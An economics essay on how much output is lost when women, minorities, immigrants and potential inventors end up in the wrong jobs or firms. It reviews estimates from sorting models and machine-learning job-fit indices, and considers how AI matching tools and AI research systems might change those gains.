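*Gender Gaps across the Spectrum of Development* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2024) examined the personnel records of more than 100,000 people hired by one global firm in 100 countries, and found that women performed better where they were under-represented. This is what should happen if barriers keep out all but the most talented women. A 2022 draft, *Gender Roles and the Misallocation of Labour Across Countries*, reports that the average woman at the firm was more productive than the average man, and that this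 gap was smaller in countries where more women had paid work. The evidence comes from a single employer, so it supports this explanation but does not confirm the size of the American gain.

### What is left to gain

Hsieh and colleagues calculate that removing the barriers that remained in 2010 would raise GDP by 9.9 per cent. This is the figure in their paper most relevant to AI, because it measures how much of this kind of reallocation was still available. They consider the gain modest and give it as a reason to expect slower American growth than in the previous half-century. At the historical pace of 0.7 percentage points a year, it would run out in about fourteen years.

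The 9.9 per cent estimate of the remaining gain is less certain than the historical result. As a check, Hsieh and colleagues assumed that every difference between the groups' jobs in 2010 reflected talent, and that these differences in talent had always existed. Falling barriers still accounted for 36 per cent of growth since 1960. But under that assumption no barriers remained in 2010, so the remaining gain is zero. Some of the estimated barriers may be differences in talent. The estimated barrier for white women in construction, for example, was still large in 2010, but Hsieh and colleagues say the cause may be a comparative disadvantage in heavy physical work.

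Long and rigid working hours may also help explain why men and women still do different jobs. *Barriers to Gender Convergence* (2026) presents a model of married couples in which inflexible jobs and social norms produce the gaps between men and women. The model's gap in occupations is 118 per cent as large as the real one, but its gap in participation is more than twice the real one and its wage gap is only about half. The explanation is therefore plausible for occupations but much less exact for participation and wages. If it is right, changing working hours would do more to move women into other occupations than telling them about vacancies.

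The 9.9 per cent excludes several kinds of mismatch, and any gains from using AI to fix them would be additional. The model assumes that white men face no barriers, so it treats a gifted white man from a poor family who never went to college as perfectly placed. It also misses obstacles that affect every group equally, because the method detects barriers only as differences from white men. The model assumes that everyone knows their own talents and picks the best available occupation, which excludes people who never heard of a better job. It has only one representative employer, so it can't capture the loss when a good engineer works at a badly run firm.

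The estimate also does not consider immigrants separately. *The Allocation of Immigrant Talent* (2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, applies a similar model to them and finds that removing all their barriers would raise American output by 1.5 per cent. More than half of this gain would come from easing the barriers from legal status, language and recent arrival together. AI translation might help with language, but governments decide legal status.

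The 2019 model also has no role for new ideas. Brouillette (2025), in *The Lost Marie Curies and Foregone Economic Growth*, estimates that removing all the barriers facing women who might have become inventors would raise American income per person by 14.2 per cent in the long run. Women made up 49 per cent of lawyers and 46 per cent of doctors aged 25 to 45 in 2023, but only 14 per cent of inventors. Adding the 14.2 per cent to the 9.9 per cent would double-count some of the women moving into science and engineering.

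*Task-Based Discrimination* (Hurst, Rubinstein and Shimizu, 2024) examines the barriers facing Black men by dividing occupations into the tasks they involve. In 1960, 2 per cent of Black men with a degree worked in sales, against 12 per cent of white men with a degree. By 2018 the figure was about 10 per cent for both. White men with a degree are still twice as likely as Black men with one to work in engineering. Hurst and colleagues estimate that barriers to work involving contact with customers and colleagues fell from 1960 to 2018, but that barriers to abstract, analytical work stopped falling around 1990. They estimate that about half of the barrier to abstract work comes from differences in skill, which they attribute to past discrimination and unequal schooling.

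Among men with the same education, Black men earned about a third less than white men in 1960 and about 18 per cent less in 1980, and the gap has hardly moved since. Between 1980 and 2018, falling barriers and narrower skill gaps cut the gap by about 5.5 log points (roughly, percentage points). But pay for abstract work rose sharply, which widened the gap by about 7 points because Black men were less likely to do such work and earned less from it when they did.

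The 9.9 per cent could change too, because it is estimated at 2010 prices. If AI makes analytical work more valuable, keeping capable people out of it loses more output, so removing the barriers gains more. The gain shrinks if AI makes that work cheap.

### Why a matching tool would have missed most of it

An AI system that matched résumés to jobs in 1960 might have helped Sandra Day O'Connor, who already had a law degree. It would have done nothing for a woman with the same gift for law who had gone to secretarial college, and might well have recommended her for a job as a secretary. Cases like hers matter more in the estimates, because falling barriers to training account on their own for 36 per cent of growth in market GDP per person, and falling pay discrimination for about 8 per cent.

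Better information about applicants' skills could have delivered only part of even the 8 per cent. In the supplement, Hsieh and colleagues model pay discrimination as a dislike of hiring certain people, which such information would not remove. Better information could help with employers who underpay women or Black applicants because they can't judge them individually. The estimated wedge includes the effects of both kinds of employer, and the data on wages and occupations do not separate them.

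The model exaggerates the point in one respect, because people in it cannot retrain or change occupation once they start work. Real workers do both, and a matching tool could help them. But the wage data suggest that these moves by adults played a limited part for white women, since most of the change came from new generations who started their careers in a better position.

Cheaper training would not be enough either. If half of a τ of 10 came from barriers to training, the formula implies that a woman in 1960 paid about 70,000 times as much as a man for the same legal training. No law school charged that much, so the number makes sense only as a stand-in for exclusion. By the same formula, an AI tutor that halved the cost of training would lower τ by only about 7 per cent. It would do more if it also changed who gets into a profession or who considers trying.

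Brouillette attributes most of the gender gap among inventors to girls' lack of exposure to invention as a career while they are growing up. If discrimination kept out all but the best women, female researchers would probably be much more productive than male ones, but they are only slightly more productive. Mothers in research work about 5 per cent fewer hours than women without children, which is too small a difference to account for so few women inventors. Brouillette infers the effect of exposure from what the other barriers leave unexplained, so his estimate includes anything else that discourages girls early. An AI adviser would have to reach girls at 15 to increase their exposure, and the effect on output would take decades to arrive.

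## How much output is lost because workers are in jobs or firms that suit them badly?

People also end up in the wrong work for reasons other than discrimination and unequal schooling. An accountant may drive a taxi because his town has no accounting firm, and a good engineer may spend her career at a badly run company. Economists have estimated how much output is lost to such mismatches across the whole workforce by testing people's skills, comparing what different firms pay the same person, and training algorithms on career records. Most estimates of the gain from fixing the mismatches fall between 1 and 10 per cent of output. Where an estimate falls in that range depends heavily on whether it includes the cost of finding the better match.

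### Skills that don't fit the job

The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills tests literacy, numeracy and problem-solving among people aged 16 to 65 and asks about their jobs. In the 2023 round, according to the OECD's *Adult skills and productivity*, nearly 35 per cent of workers held a job that required more or less education than they had, and slightly more than 35 per cent worked outside the field they had studied. About 11 per cent were mismatched in both ways. Korea has the largest share of people working outside their field but does much better at matching education levels. Switzerland does very well on education levels but also has trouble matching people to their fields.

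Another measure uses test scores instead of certificates. Researchers set a normal range for each occupation from the scores of workers who say their skills suit the job. Workers who score above the range count as over-skilled, and those who score below it as under-skilled. *Skills mismatch, productivity and policies* found that on average 18 per cent of workers in OECD countries were over-skilled and 7 per cent under-skilled.

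Depending on the definition, a tenth to a third of workers are mismatched, but these shares don't measure lost output. A history graduate who manages a bar may do it better than someone without a degree, and output is lost only if another employer would have gained more from hiring her. Muge Adalet McGowan and Dan Andrews found signs of such losses in *Labour Market Mismatch and Labour Productivity* (2015). Labour productivity was lower where more workers were over-skilled, probably because the most productive firms had trouble attracting skilled people and so could not grow at the expense of weaker firms. The losses can be large because, even within a narrowly defined American industry, a firm near the top of the productivity ranking gets about twice as much output from the same inputs as one near the bottom.

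The OECD's economists compared labour productivity across twelve industries in almost 30 countries. After allowing for average skills and for anything that affects a whole country or industry, they found lower productivity where more workers were mismatched in both education and field. They estimate that mismatch explains about 12 per cent of the productivity gap between the average OECD country and the best performers. They also calculate that an 18 per cent rise in productivity would close about a third of a similar gap, which implies that the whole gap is about 54 per cent of the average country's output. Removing the part due to mismatch would therefore raise output by roughly 6 per cent.

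That figure is based on a correlation. An industry with poor managers would probably place people badly and also produce little for other reasons, and the calculation would attribute all of the lost output to mismatch. Some people also choose jobs below their qualifications for the hours or location and would not want a better match.

*Multidimensional Skill Mismatch* (Guvenen and colleagues, 2020) followed Americans for years and compared their aptitude scores with the skills that experts say their occupations need. Being in the best-matched tenth of workers rather than the worst-matched tenth was associated with wages about 11 per cent higher over the following decade. Part of the wage loss from a bad match persists in later jobs, because people learn less in work that doesn't suit them. *Multidimensional Skills, Sorting, and Human Capital Accumulation* (Lise and Postel-Vinay, 2020) estimated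 a model of job search on similar data and found that output falls far more when a worker lacks the cognitive skills a job needs than when a worker has more than it needs. Over-skilled workers outnumber under-skilled ones by more than two to one in the OECD's data, so the more common kind of mismatch reduces output less per worker, at least within the job itself.

The 11 per cent is not a national gain, because it leaves out the effect on other workers.

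### Why it matters whether a good worker adds more at some firms

Moving skilled people to productive firms raises output only if their skill adds more there than it would elsewhere. In the town of Ana and Ben, Ana produced 2 more than Ben as a programmer and 1 less as a teacher, so the town gained 3 when she programmed and he taught. If she had produced 2 more than him in both jobs, swapping them would not have changed total output.

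The same arithmetic applies to firms. Suppose a strong worker has skill 4 and a weak one skill 2, while a strong firm has productivity 5 and a weak one 3. If a worker's output is skill plus productivity, the strong worker adds 2 more than the weak worker at either firm. Total output is 14 however the two are placed:

(4 + 5) + (2 + 3) = (4 + 3) + (2 + 5) = 14

If output is skill times productivity, the strong worker adds 10 more than the weak one at the strong firm but only 6 more at the weak firm. Now the placement matters:

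(4 × 5) + (2 × 3) = 26, but (4 × 3) + (2 × 5) = 22

Workers and firms are complements when a better worker raises output more at a strong firm than at a weak one. Gary Becker showed in 1973, in a theory of marriage, that with complementarity and no search frictions, total output is highest when the best pair with the best and the rest pair off in order. His result also applies to workers and employers, as Ehrl notes in *High wage workers and high productivity firms*. If good workers add more at weak firms, the best arrangement is the opposite, with the most talented managers at the companies in the most trouble.

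To estimate the gains from better sorting, economists therefore need to know how strong complementarity is. Firms rarely record what each employee produces, so most of the evidence comes from wages.

### Estimating sorting from pay

John Abowd, Francis Kramarz and David Margolis proposed the standard method in 1999. They wrote a person's wage as

log wage = worker effect + firm effect + residual

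The worker effect is what someone earns above or below others wherever they work, and the firm effect is the premium a firm pays to everyone. Economists separate the two by studying people who change employers. If staff who move from firm X to firm Y usually gain 10 per cent in pay, Y's firm effect is about 10 per cent higher than X's. Economists then look at whether workers with high worker effects tend to work at firms with high firm effects.

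In studies that split wages into worker and firm effects, high-wage workers often don't seem to be concentrated in high-wage firms. *An Empirical Model of Wage Dispersion with Sorting* (Bagger and Lentz, 2017) applied this method to Danish records and attributed 72 per cent of the variation in log wages to worker effects, 14 per cent to firm effects and practically nothing to sorting.

Part of the reason is that few people move between any two firms. Suppose a small firm hires one person from elsewhere, and her pay rises by 10 per cent for reasons unrelated to the firm. The calculation treats the rise as a premium paid by the firm and subtracts it from the pay of everyone who works there to get their worker effects, so they all look less able than they are. Errors like this make high-paying firms appear to employ weak workers, which hides real sorting. In *How Much Should we Trust Estimates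 of Firm Effects and Worker Sorting?*, Thibaut Lamadon and several co-authors found that this bias was severe in data from the United States and several European countries.

The decomposition still allows a rough estimate of what better sorting might be worth. Because it adds worker and firm effects in logarithms, a firm's premium raises everyone's pay by the same percentage. This creates a mild complementarity, since highly paid workers gain more money from the premium than badly paid ones. In the Danish figures, the covariance between worker and firm effects is about −0.001, and it would rise to about 0.031 if the highest-wage workers all went to the highest-paying firms. If pay tracked output and both effects followed bell curves, this change would raise total output by e^0.032 − 1, or about 3 per cent. That figure is probably too high, because the bias from having few movers exaggerates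 the differences between firms and hides existing sorting.

The assumption that pay tracks output is even weaker. In Germany, some workers who move to a better-paying firm move to a less productive one, so steering people towards high wages would not always raise output. *Identifying Sorting* (Eeckhout and Kircher, 2011) shows a more general problem. A weak worker may earn less at an excellent firm than at a middling one, because the excellent firm gives up the chance to hire someone better and bargains the wage down to compensate. An economy in which good workers belong at good firms can produce the same wages as one in which they belong at bad firms. Economists can use wage data to estimate how much output is lost to mismatch, but not to tell whether good workers should move to better or worse firms.

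### Output under the best re-sorting

Several economists have tried to get around this by using job moves as well as wages. In *Identifying Equilibrium Models of Labor Market Sorting*, Hagedorn, Law and Manovskii (2017) added search frictions to a model like Becker's. They proved that, in this model, wages and job moves are enough to work out what any worker would produce at any firm, including firms where that person has never worked. A researcher can then use those estimates to look for the arrangement of workers across firms that produces the most.

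They applied the method to Germany and found strong sorting already in place, with a rank correlation of 0.76 between workers and firms (1 would mean perfect sorting). The worker-and-firm decomposition gives about 0.21 for a comparable period. Keeping their ranking of workers but ranking firms without using wages gives 0.24. The room left for better sorting depends on which estimate is right. *Sorting and Wage Inequality* (Kantenga and Law, 2016) gives some reason to doubt the simple decomposition. Its sorting model, which lets people search while employed, fits German wages about as well as the decomposition does with far fewer parameters, and its direct test rejects the restrictions behind the decomposition.

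Bagger and Lentz extended the calculation to output. They ranked firms by the share of new hires who came directly from other employers rather than from unemployment, reasoning that workers leave worse firms for better ones. In their model, workers choose how hard to look for a better job. If skill and firm productivity are complementary, skilled workers gain more from reaching a productive firm, so they look harder and get there more often. The estimates for Denmark imply a correlation of 0.37 between workers' skill and firms' productivity.

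They also ran the standard decomposition on careers simulated from their own model. It attributed only 6 per cent of wage variation to sorting, although their breakdown of the model's wages attributes 40 per cent to it. So when the standard decomposition finds almost no sorting in real wage data, that is weak evidence that there is none. About three-quarters of the 40 per cent comes from skilled workers getting better deals from their employers, and only a quarter from their being at more productive firms. Pay can therefore rise much more than output when a worker moves.

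They estimate that perfect sorting would raise Danish output by 8.1 per cent if the same workers could be rearranged among the same jobs at no cost, but that at current search costs the best a planner could achieve is a gain of 1.4 per cent after paying for the search. The planner would have people search more overall, yet the economy would end up slightly less sorted than it is now, because the extra search needed to get every skilled worker into a top firm costs more than it adds to output.

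Misallocation is defined as a shortfall from a *feasible* arrangement, so only the 1.4 per cent is waste. Most of the 8.1 per cent is out of reach because finding people is expensive, but an AI tool that made search much cheaper would bring some of it within reach.

In a 2014 draft, Bagger and Lentz estimated the correlation between skill and productivity in Denmark at only 0.12 and the gain from perfect sorting at 7.7 per cent. Their estimate of the correlation tripled in a later draft but the estimated gain hardly changed, so the earlier draft is a partial check on the gain.

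All these models place workers on one scale of skill and firms on one scale of productivity, so every employer would agree on who the best worker is. This seriously limits how well the models can measure fit, because a brilliant researcher and a brilliant salesperson are not interchangeable.

### Algorithms that learn who fits where

Machine learning makes the single scale unnecessary. In *JAQ of all trades*, Coraggio, Pagano and colleagues (2025) built an index of job allocation quality from Swedish records of about 1.5 million employees at 9,000 firms between 2001 and 2010. They trained an algorithm on the most productive tenth of firms to predict each employee's occupation from education, age, sex, past jobs and other résumé-type information, then applied it to employees at the other firms. An employee scores 1 if their actual occupation is the one the algorithm rates most likely and 0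 otherwise, and a firm's index is the average score of its employees.

On employees outside its training data, the algorithm scored 68 per cent on a combined measure of accuracy, where random guesses would score at most 5 per cent. About half of employees were in their predicted best occupation, and they earned 2.4 per cent more than others with the same characteristics or the same job. Among people who changed both employer and occupation, those who moved into their best-suited occupation gained about 3 per cent in pay compared with other movers, and those who moved out of it lost about 10 per cent.

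Firms that scored better on the index also produced more. A score one standard deviation (31 percentage points) higher went with 11.5 per cent more sales and 6 per cent more value added per employee. An earlier version, which Tåg, Pagano and Coraggio summarise in *How does job matching improve productivity in the workplace?*, put the difference in sales at 15.7 per cent. The link shrinks as Coraggio and colleagues allow for more differences between firms, such as their mix of occupations and the quality of their staff. In the strictest comparison, one standard deviation goes with only about 1.4 per cent more value added. When they compare a firm only with itself in other years, the link is no longer reliable, perhaps because the index is too noisy to track small changes.

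They don't estimate a gain for the whole economy, but their results imply a range. An increase in the index from 0.5 to 1 is associated with about 10 per cent more value added per employee in the simplest comparison and about 2 per cent more in the strictest. The pay premium suggests a gain near the low end. If half of all employees were paid 2.4 per cent more, the total wage bill would rise by 1.2 per cent, though workers may receive only part of the value they add. Even the 2 per cent gain assumes that everyone could find a vacancy in their best occupation, but there would not be enough vacancies.

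The link with productivity could be circular because the algorithm is trained on productive firms, so the index might measure how closely a firm resembles productive firms in general. But the link remained when Coraggio and colleagues left the training firms out of the comparison and repeated the exercise with algorithms trained on random firms.

The algorithm also learns the top firms' prejudices. The 1,000 employees it most confidently assigned to secretarial or data-entry jobs were all women, compared with 1 per cent in one category of senior manager. A firm that kept women out of management would not score lower for it if the best firms did the same, so the index would miss much of the misallocation that Hsieh and colleagues measured.

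The index also improves largely without anyone changing jobs. Changes among people who stayed in the same job account for about half of the variation in firms' yearly changes in the index. Some of this must be real learning, but some probably arises because the algorithm counts years spent in each occupation, so anyone who works as an electrician for long enough will be rated as well suited to the job.

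Choi and Milone, in *Human Capital in Context*, judge fit by how long people stay, which requires no list of good firms to copy. Their reasoning is that employers and workers discover the quality of a match by experience, and bad matches break up. They used the records of 101 million workers and 8.4 million firms, collected by the data company Revelio Labs, and trained a model that gives each pairing of a worker and a firm a score. The scores are chosen to predict departures as well as possible in the equation

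log-odds of leaving this year = (a term for time in the job) − 6.49 × match score

so a score higher by 0.1 cuts the odds of leaving by 48 per cent (e^−0.649 is 0.52).

About half of the variation in match scores comes from some workers fitting in better than others wherever they go, and 44 per cent from some firms suiting their workers better than others do. These shares overlap, and together they explain 73 per cent of the variation. The remaining 27 per cent depends on the particular pairing of worker and firm, which a single ranking of workers cannot capture. Workers earn 7.9 per cent more for each extra 0.1 of match score, but only 1.3 per cent more once Choi and Milone control for everything that is constant for a worker or a firm. The premium fades to zero among people who have been in the job for a long time.

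The model can also score pairings of workers and employers that never happened, which a tool for reallocating people would need to do. When Choi and Milone used it to rank about a thousand possible employers for each person who changed jobs, it put the actual new employer first in roughly 0.7 per cent of cases, 6.8 times the rate expected by chance. They had not trained it to predict the next employer, and the employer someone joins isn't necessarily the one that suits them best.

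The study gives no estimate of extra output for the economy. Firms with a score 0.1 higher grow their revenue 5.4 percentage points faster over the next year than others in their industry, but some of that growth may be revenue taken from competitors. Length of stay is also an imperfect sign of a good match, as Choi and Milone acknowledge. People stay in jobs that suit them badly when leaving is difficult, and they leave jobs that suit them well when success gets them a better offer.

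### Differences between countries

The gains could be larger where labour markets work less well. Oriana Bandiera and colleagues, in *Meritocracy across Countries*, compared workers' skills with what their jobs require for over 120,000 people in 28 countries, and found a closer match in richer countries. This could mean that better matching makes countries richer, or that richer countries have more jobs that use people's skills.

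The OECD's 2023 survey data show that even fairly rich countries differ widely in how well they match skilled workers to firms. In New Zealand, workers' test scores rise steadily with the size of the firm, as they should if larger firms are more productive and make better use of skill. In Slovakia, people at large firms score lower than people at small ones. In Italy, shrinking firms employ better-skilled workers than growing firms do. If Italy's skilled workers were spread across growing and shrinking firms as in the average OECD country, productivity in its market sector could be more than 4 per cent higher. The survey doesn't record firms' productivity, so the OECD treats growth in staff as a sign of a productive firm.

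The gains in the table can't be added together, because they describe overlapping groups of people. They also overlap with the 9.9 per cent that Hsieh and colleagues estimated for the barriers still facing women and Black men, since a woman kept out of engineering may also be at the wrong firm and in a job below her qualifications. An asterisk marks a rough figure derived from a study's results but not reported in the study.

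| Estimate | What changes | Gain in output | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, average member country | Mismatch in education and field falls to the level of the three best countries | about 6%* | Correlation between industries, not an experiment |
| OECD, Italy | Skilled workers are spread across growing and shrinking firms as in the average country | over 4% | Growth in staff stands in for productivity |
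| Worker-and-firm wage decomposition, Denmark | The highest-wage workers go to the highest-paying firms | about 3%* | Treats pay as output |
| Bagger and Lentz, no search costs | The most skilled workers go to the most productive firms | 8.1% | Assumes that rearranging people is free |
| Bagger and Lentz, present search costs | People and firms search as a planner would choose | 1.4% | One scale of skill for everybody |
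| Coraggio and colleagues, Sweden | Everyone works in their predicted best occupation | 2 to 10%* | Copies top firms and ignores how many vacancies there are |
| *Human Capital in Context* | Workers go to the firms where they would stay longest | no estimate | Staying in a job may not mean it fits |

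## Could finding more inventors, entrepreneurs and managers raise growth itself?

When an accountant moves to a job that suits her better, the extra output comes from her alone. An inventor can also make other people more productive, because everyone can use a new idea at the same time. Suppose 1,000 people who each produce $100,000 a year move to better-suited jobs and produce 10 per cent more. The country gains $10 million a year. If one of them instead invents something that makes a $30 trillion economy 0.001 per cent more productive, the gain is $300 million a year, and it continues after she retires. Entrepreneurs and managers can have a similar effect when competitors copy their methods. Keeping a few people out of these occupations could therefore reduce output more than having many people in slightly unsuitable jobs elsewhere.

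### Talent that goes into redistributing income

High pay does not always lead able people to the work where they add most to output. *The Allocation of Talent* (Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny, 1991) models an economy in which people choose between running a firm, working for someone else, and rent seeking, which means taking income from others rather than producing more. An official who lives on bribes is a rent seeker. Lawyers and financial traders partly seek rents and partly add to output. For example, a trader who profits at the expense of a less informed one also helps to move prices closer to what assets are worth.

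In this model, a founder with twice the ability makes more than twice the profit, because her better methods apply to everything the firm produces. Ability pays off in the same way for an official who collects bribes over a large territory. The most able people go wherever they can spread their ability over the largest operation. Each generation copies the best methods of the one before, so the ability of the best entrepreneur determines the economy's growth rate.

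If the best entrepreneur in each generation improves on existing methods by 60 per cent, technology is 4.1 times as productive after three generations. If officials can run larger operations than founders, the ablest people become officials. The best remaining entrepreneur might then manage an improvement of only 30 per cent, making technology 2.2 times as productive over the same period, so rent seeking lowers growth itself. If founders can run the larger operations, the ablest people stay in business and growth doesn't change. Rent seeking then only lowers the level of income, because it uses up workers and attracts some of the weaker founders. Oddly, the model also implies that excluding a minority from the army or government can speed up growth, because its ablest members start businesses instead.

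The economist William Baumol independently made much the same argument in 1990, drawing mostly on history. He thought that societies differ less in how many enterprising people they have than in what they reward those people for doing. His examples came from ancient Rome, early China, and Europe in the Middle Ages and Renaissance. Murphy and colleagues mention the great chemist Lavoisier, who worked mainly as a tax collector in eighteenth-century France.

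Their statistical evidence is weaker than their theory. They used the share of a country's college students in engineering as a rough measure of talent in entrepreneurship, and the share in law as a rough measure of talent in rent seeking. Across 91 countries, an extra 10 percentage points in engineering in 1970 was associated with annual growth about 0.5 points faster over the next 15 years. An extra 10 points in law was associated with growth about 0.3 points slower, although that estimate could easily be due to chance. When they controlled for investment, schooling, government spending and political upheaval, the link with engineering disappeared in the full sample. In the 55 countries with more than 10,000 students, it fell by more than half, while the link with law became slightly stronger. Countries that train many engineers also tend to invest more, so having many engineers may be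 a sign of good policy as much as a cause of growth.

The theory implies that an AI career tool ranking jobs by expected pay would steer able people into rent seeking wherever rent seeking pays best.

### Who becomes an inventor

The best evidence on missing inventors comes from *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2019), in which Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues linked patents to tax records for 1.2 million inventors. Children from the richest 1 per cent of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-median incomes. Early ability explained only part of the gap. Among children with the same primary-school maths scores, those from richer families were still more likely to become inventors.

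Bell and colleagues think that much of the rest comes from exposure to invention during childhood. Children tend to patent in the same narrow field of technology as their fathers. Children who move to an area with many inventors become more likely to invent, and Benjamin Jones notes in his lecture slides *Human Capital and Innovation* (2022) that the effect increases with the share of childhood they spend there. Better schools could explain why such children succeed in general, but less easily why they patent in one particular field. According to a summary of the findings by the research group Opportunity Insights, the gender gap in innovation would halve if girls were as exposed to female inventors as boys are to male ones.

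Bell and colleagues calculate that the United States would have about four times as many inventors if women, minorities and children from low-income families invented at the same rate as white men from high-income families. Opportunity Insights summarizes this as a quadrupling of the "innovation rate", which is a stronger claim because the new inventors might produce fewer or less useful inventions than existing ones. There is some evidence that they would not, since the same groups are as under-represented among the inventors of the most cited patents as among inventors generally. But the calculation assumes that everyone could match the most privileged group, whose rate reflects all its advantages and not just its exposure to invention. It also leaves out what the new inventors would have produced in other careers.

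Low pay probably doesn't keep people from becoming inventors. Patent holders earn an average of about $256,000 a year in their mid-forties, so a child who knew about the career and could afford the training would have good reason to choose it.

Talent also goes to waste in poor countries. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) followed the careers of people who competed as teenagers in the International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants from every country face the same problems. Contestants from low-income countries later published 34 per cent fewer papers and received 56 per cent fewer citations than contestants from rich countries with equal scores. The loss matters because this small group produces many leading mathematicians. Half of the winners since 1990 of the Fields Medal, one of the highest prizes in mathematics, had won Olympiad medals as teenagers, according to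 UPEN, a network of British universities. Agarwal and Gaule estimate that the world could produce knowledge at least 10 per cent faster if people this talented from developing countries took a full part in science.

A teenager from a poor country has probably had less coaching than a rich-country contestant with the same score, so she may be more talented, and the true loss may be larger. But a contestant who leaves mathematics to run a company at home may be doing something valuable that a count of papers would miss.

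### Choosing better inventors

Some of the gain might come from choosing different inventors rather than training more of them. Celik (2023), in *Does the Cream Always Rise to the Top?*, linked American patents granted between 1976 and 2006 to the 1930 census by surname. People whose surnames were associated with high incomes in 1930 were much more likely to become inventors, but those who did were no more productive than other inventors. People whose surnames were associated with more education were no more likely to become inventors, but those who did were more prolific.

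Celik explains the pattern with a model in which young people compete for a limited number of places in inventor training. Talent and schooling help them win a place, but so does spending on credentials that don't improve their ability. A mediocre applicant from a rich family can therefore push out a gifted one from a poor family. Celik estimates that if nobody could buy an advantage this way, the economy's growth rate would rise by a tenth, for example from 2 to 2.2 per cent a year. After thirty years, output would be about 6 per cent higher than otherwise. He found similar patterns among the top managers of listed American companies, so the wrong people may also be running firms. His evidence is indirect because it relies on surnames, which are a weak guide to any one person's parents.

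Akcigit, Pearce and Prato (2024), in *Tapping into Talent*, had better data, because they could link Danish records of people's IQ scores, parents' incomes, education and patents. People with PhDs were over ten times as likely to file for a patent as other graduates. People with richer parents or higher IQs were more likely to get a PhD. But among those who enrolled in one, students with richer parents had higher IQs, which is evidence against the idea that rich families buy places for mediocre children, at least in Denmark.

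The Danish data also show why quadrupling the number of inventors might not quadruple invention. From 2002 the government made universities increase their PhD places, and the average IQ of new students fell as places rose. In the model of Akcigit and colleagues, the better first step is to help talented people who can't afford to study. A 10 per cent subsidy for research and development (R&D) raises the long-run growth rate by 6.4 per cent of its value, while spending the same money on education subsidies raises it by 9.6 per cent. But the education subsidies take about nine years to overtake the R&D subsidy, because students must finish their training first. They also do nothing if everyone can already afford to study, so they would achieve less in a more equal country. They don't reach talented people who dislike research either.

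### What four times as much research would add

Both of these models assume that better research raises the growth rate permanently. Many economists doubt this, because research effort has grown enormously without growth speeding up. They often use a model in which the stock of ideas, A, grows at the rate

growth of A = δ × R ÷ A^3

where R is research effort and δ is a constant. The 3 measures how much harder each new idea becomes to find as the stock grows, and it is close to what Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two co-authors estimated for the American economy as a whole.

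Suppose ideas add 1 per cent a year to productivity, as in Charles Jones's accounts for the United States, and research effort quadruples overnight. Growth from ideas jumps to 4 per cent, then slows as ideas accumulate and A^3 rises. It returns to 1 per cent once A^3 is four times as high as it would otherwise have been, so A is 4^(1/3) ≈ 1.59 times as high.

| Years after research effort quadruples | Growth from ideas (per cent a year) | Productivity compared with no change |
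|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | the same |
| 10 | 2.3 | 21% higher |
| 30 | 1.4 | 41% higher |
| 50 | 1.2 | 49% higher |
| 100 | 1.0 | 57% higher |
| Long run | 1.0 | 59% higher |

In this model, quadrupling research therefore raises the level of productivity but not its long-run growth rate, and the gain takes decades to arrive. Productivity growth stays constant only if research effort keeps growing three times as fast as productivity, so the long-run growth rate is a third of the growth rate of research effort. Finding missing inventors raises research effort once and doesn't make it grow faster afterwards. In an older model by Paul Romer, the growth rate depends on the amount of research, not on how fast it increases. In that model growth would stay at 4 per cent, and after fifty years productivity would be more than four times as high as without the change.

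The model with the 3 fits the past few decades better. According to *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an article from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), an American think tank, the share of inventors in the workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020, but productivity growth was weak. With the 3, a quadrupling over forty years would support growth of about 1.2 per cent a year, close to what Jones credits to ideas, so no boom should have followed.

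Under this formula, smaller improvements have modest effects. If Celik's better inventors amount to 10 per cent more research effort, productivity ends up 3 per cent higher (1.1^(1/3) = 1.03) and growth then returns to its old rate. The 10 per cent increase in the world's knowledge production that Agarwal and Gaule expect would have about the same effect. The 59 per cent gain from Bell and colleagues' missing inventors is a generous estimate, because it assumes that the newcomers would be as productive as existing inventors. That gain would also arrive more slowly than in the table, since the children would have to grow up first.

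Growth may have slowed for some reason other than ideas getting harder to find. Teresa Fort and colleagues, whose work EIG describes, examined more than four decades of data on American firms. They found that firms get at least as many ideas per dollar of research as they used to, and are about as good at turning them into growth. The slowdown comes instead from a downward trend in growth that affects all firms. According to EIG's article, ideas may be spreading more slowly from leading firms to the rest, or an ageing population and rent seeking by established companies may be holding growth back. If so, the country may have a greater shortage of people who can put ideas to use than of people who have them. Such people need not be young, since Benjamin Jones reports that founders of high-growth American firms were 45 years old on average when they started them. Better advice could reach these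 founders as adults, whereas future inventors need it as children.

### When AI also does research

AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove, and they do a growing share of research. How this affects the value of finding more human inventors depends on whether AI replaces human researchers or does only part of their work.

Suppose AI can do everything a researcher does, and does nine times as much research as people. Quadrupling the number of human researchers then raises total research effort from 10 units to 13, which raises long-run productivity by 9 per cent, compared with 59 per cent without AI. If AI does 99 times as much research as people, the gain is 1 per cent, so finding more exceptional researchers would do almost nothing to raise growth.

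AI might be able to do only half of the tasks in research, such as working out proofs and writing code, while people still choose the problems and judge the results. This example assumes that the tasks are hard to substitute for one another, with the same elasticity of one half as in the earlier example of weak links. If AI does its half in unlimited amounts for free, and researchers all move to the other half, research effort becomes four times what people could manage alone. Quadrupling the number of researchers would quadruple it again. That would still raise productivity by 59 per cent, but AI would already have raised it by 59 per cent, so each missing researcher would reduce output by more than before.

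Studies of human teams give some support to the second case. Benjamin Jones describes an analysis of 24 million papers which found that a team's impact depends more on its weaker members than a simple average would suggest. Two researchers with productivities of 1 and 9 average 5, but they would do about as well as a pair who both have the same productivity, somewhere between 1.8 and 3. If the same applies when people work with AI, an AI that is brilliant at proving theorems will not make up for a person's poor choice of problem. But choosing problems may not remain a human job, and once AI does it as well as the best scientists, the first case applies. Charles Jones allows for both possibilities, writing that AI could augment or even replace human researchers.

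AI may also change which talents are worth looking for. Olympiad contestants solve problems that someone else has set and already knows how to solve, which is close to what AI now does well. A search for missing talent based on such contests would find many people whose best-measured skill is now worth less. Some of them would also be good at choosing problems, as the many Fields medallists among former contestants suggest, but the contests don't test that directly.

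AI could also reduce how much human researchers have to learn before they can add anything new. This requirement grows with each generation as knowledge accumulates. Jones calls this the burden of knowledge, and it helps explain why inventors now file their first patents later in life and specialise more narrowly. A researcher who can ask an AI system about neighbouring fields may need less training in them.

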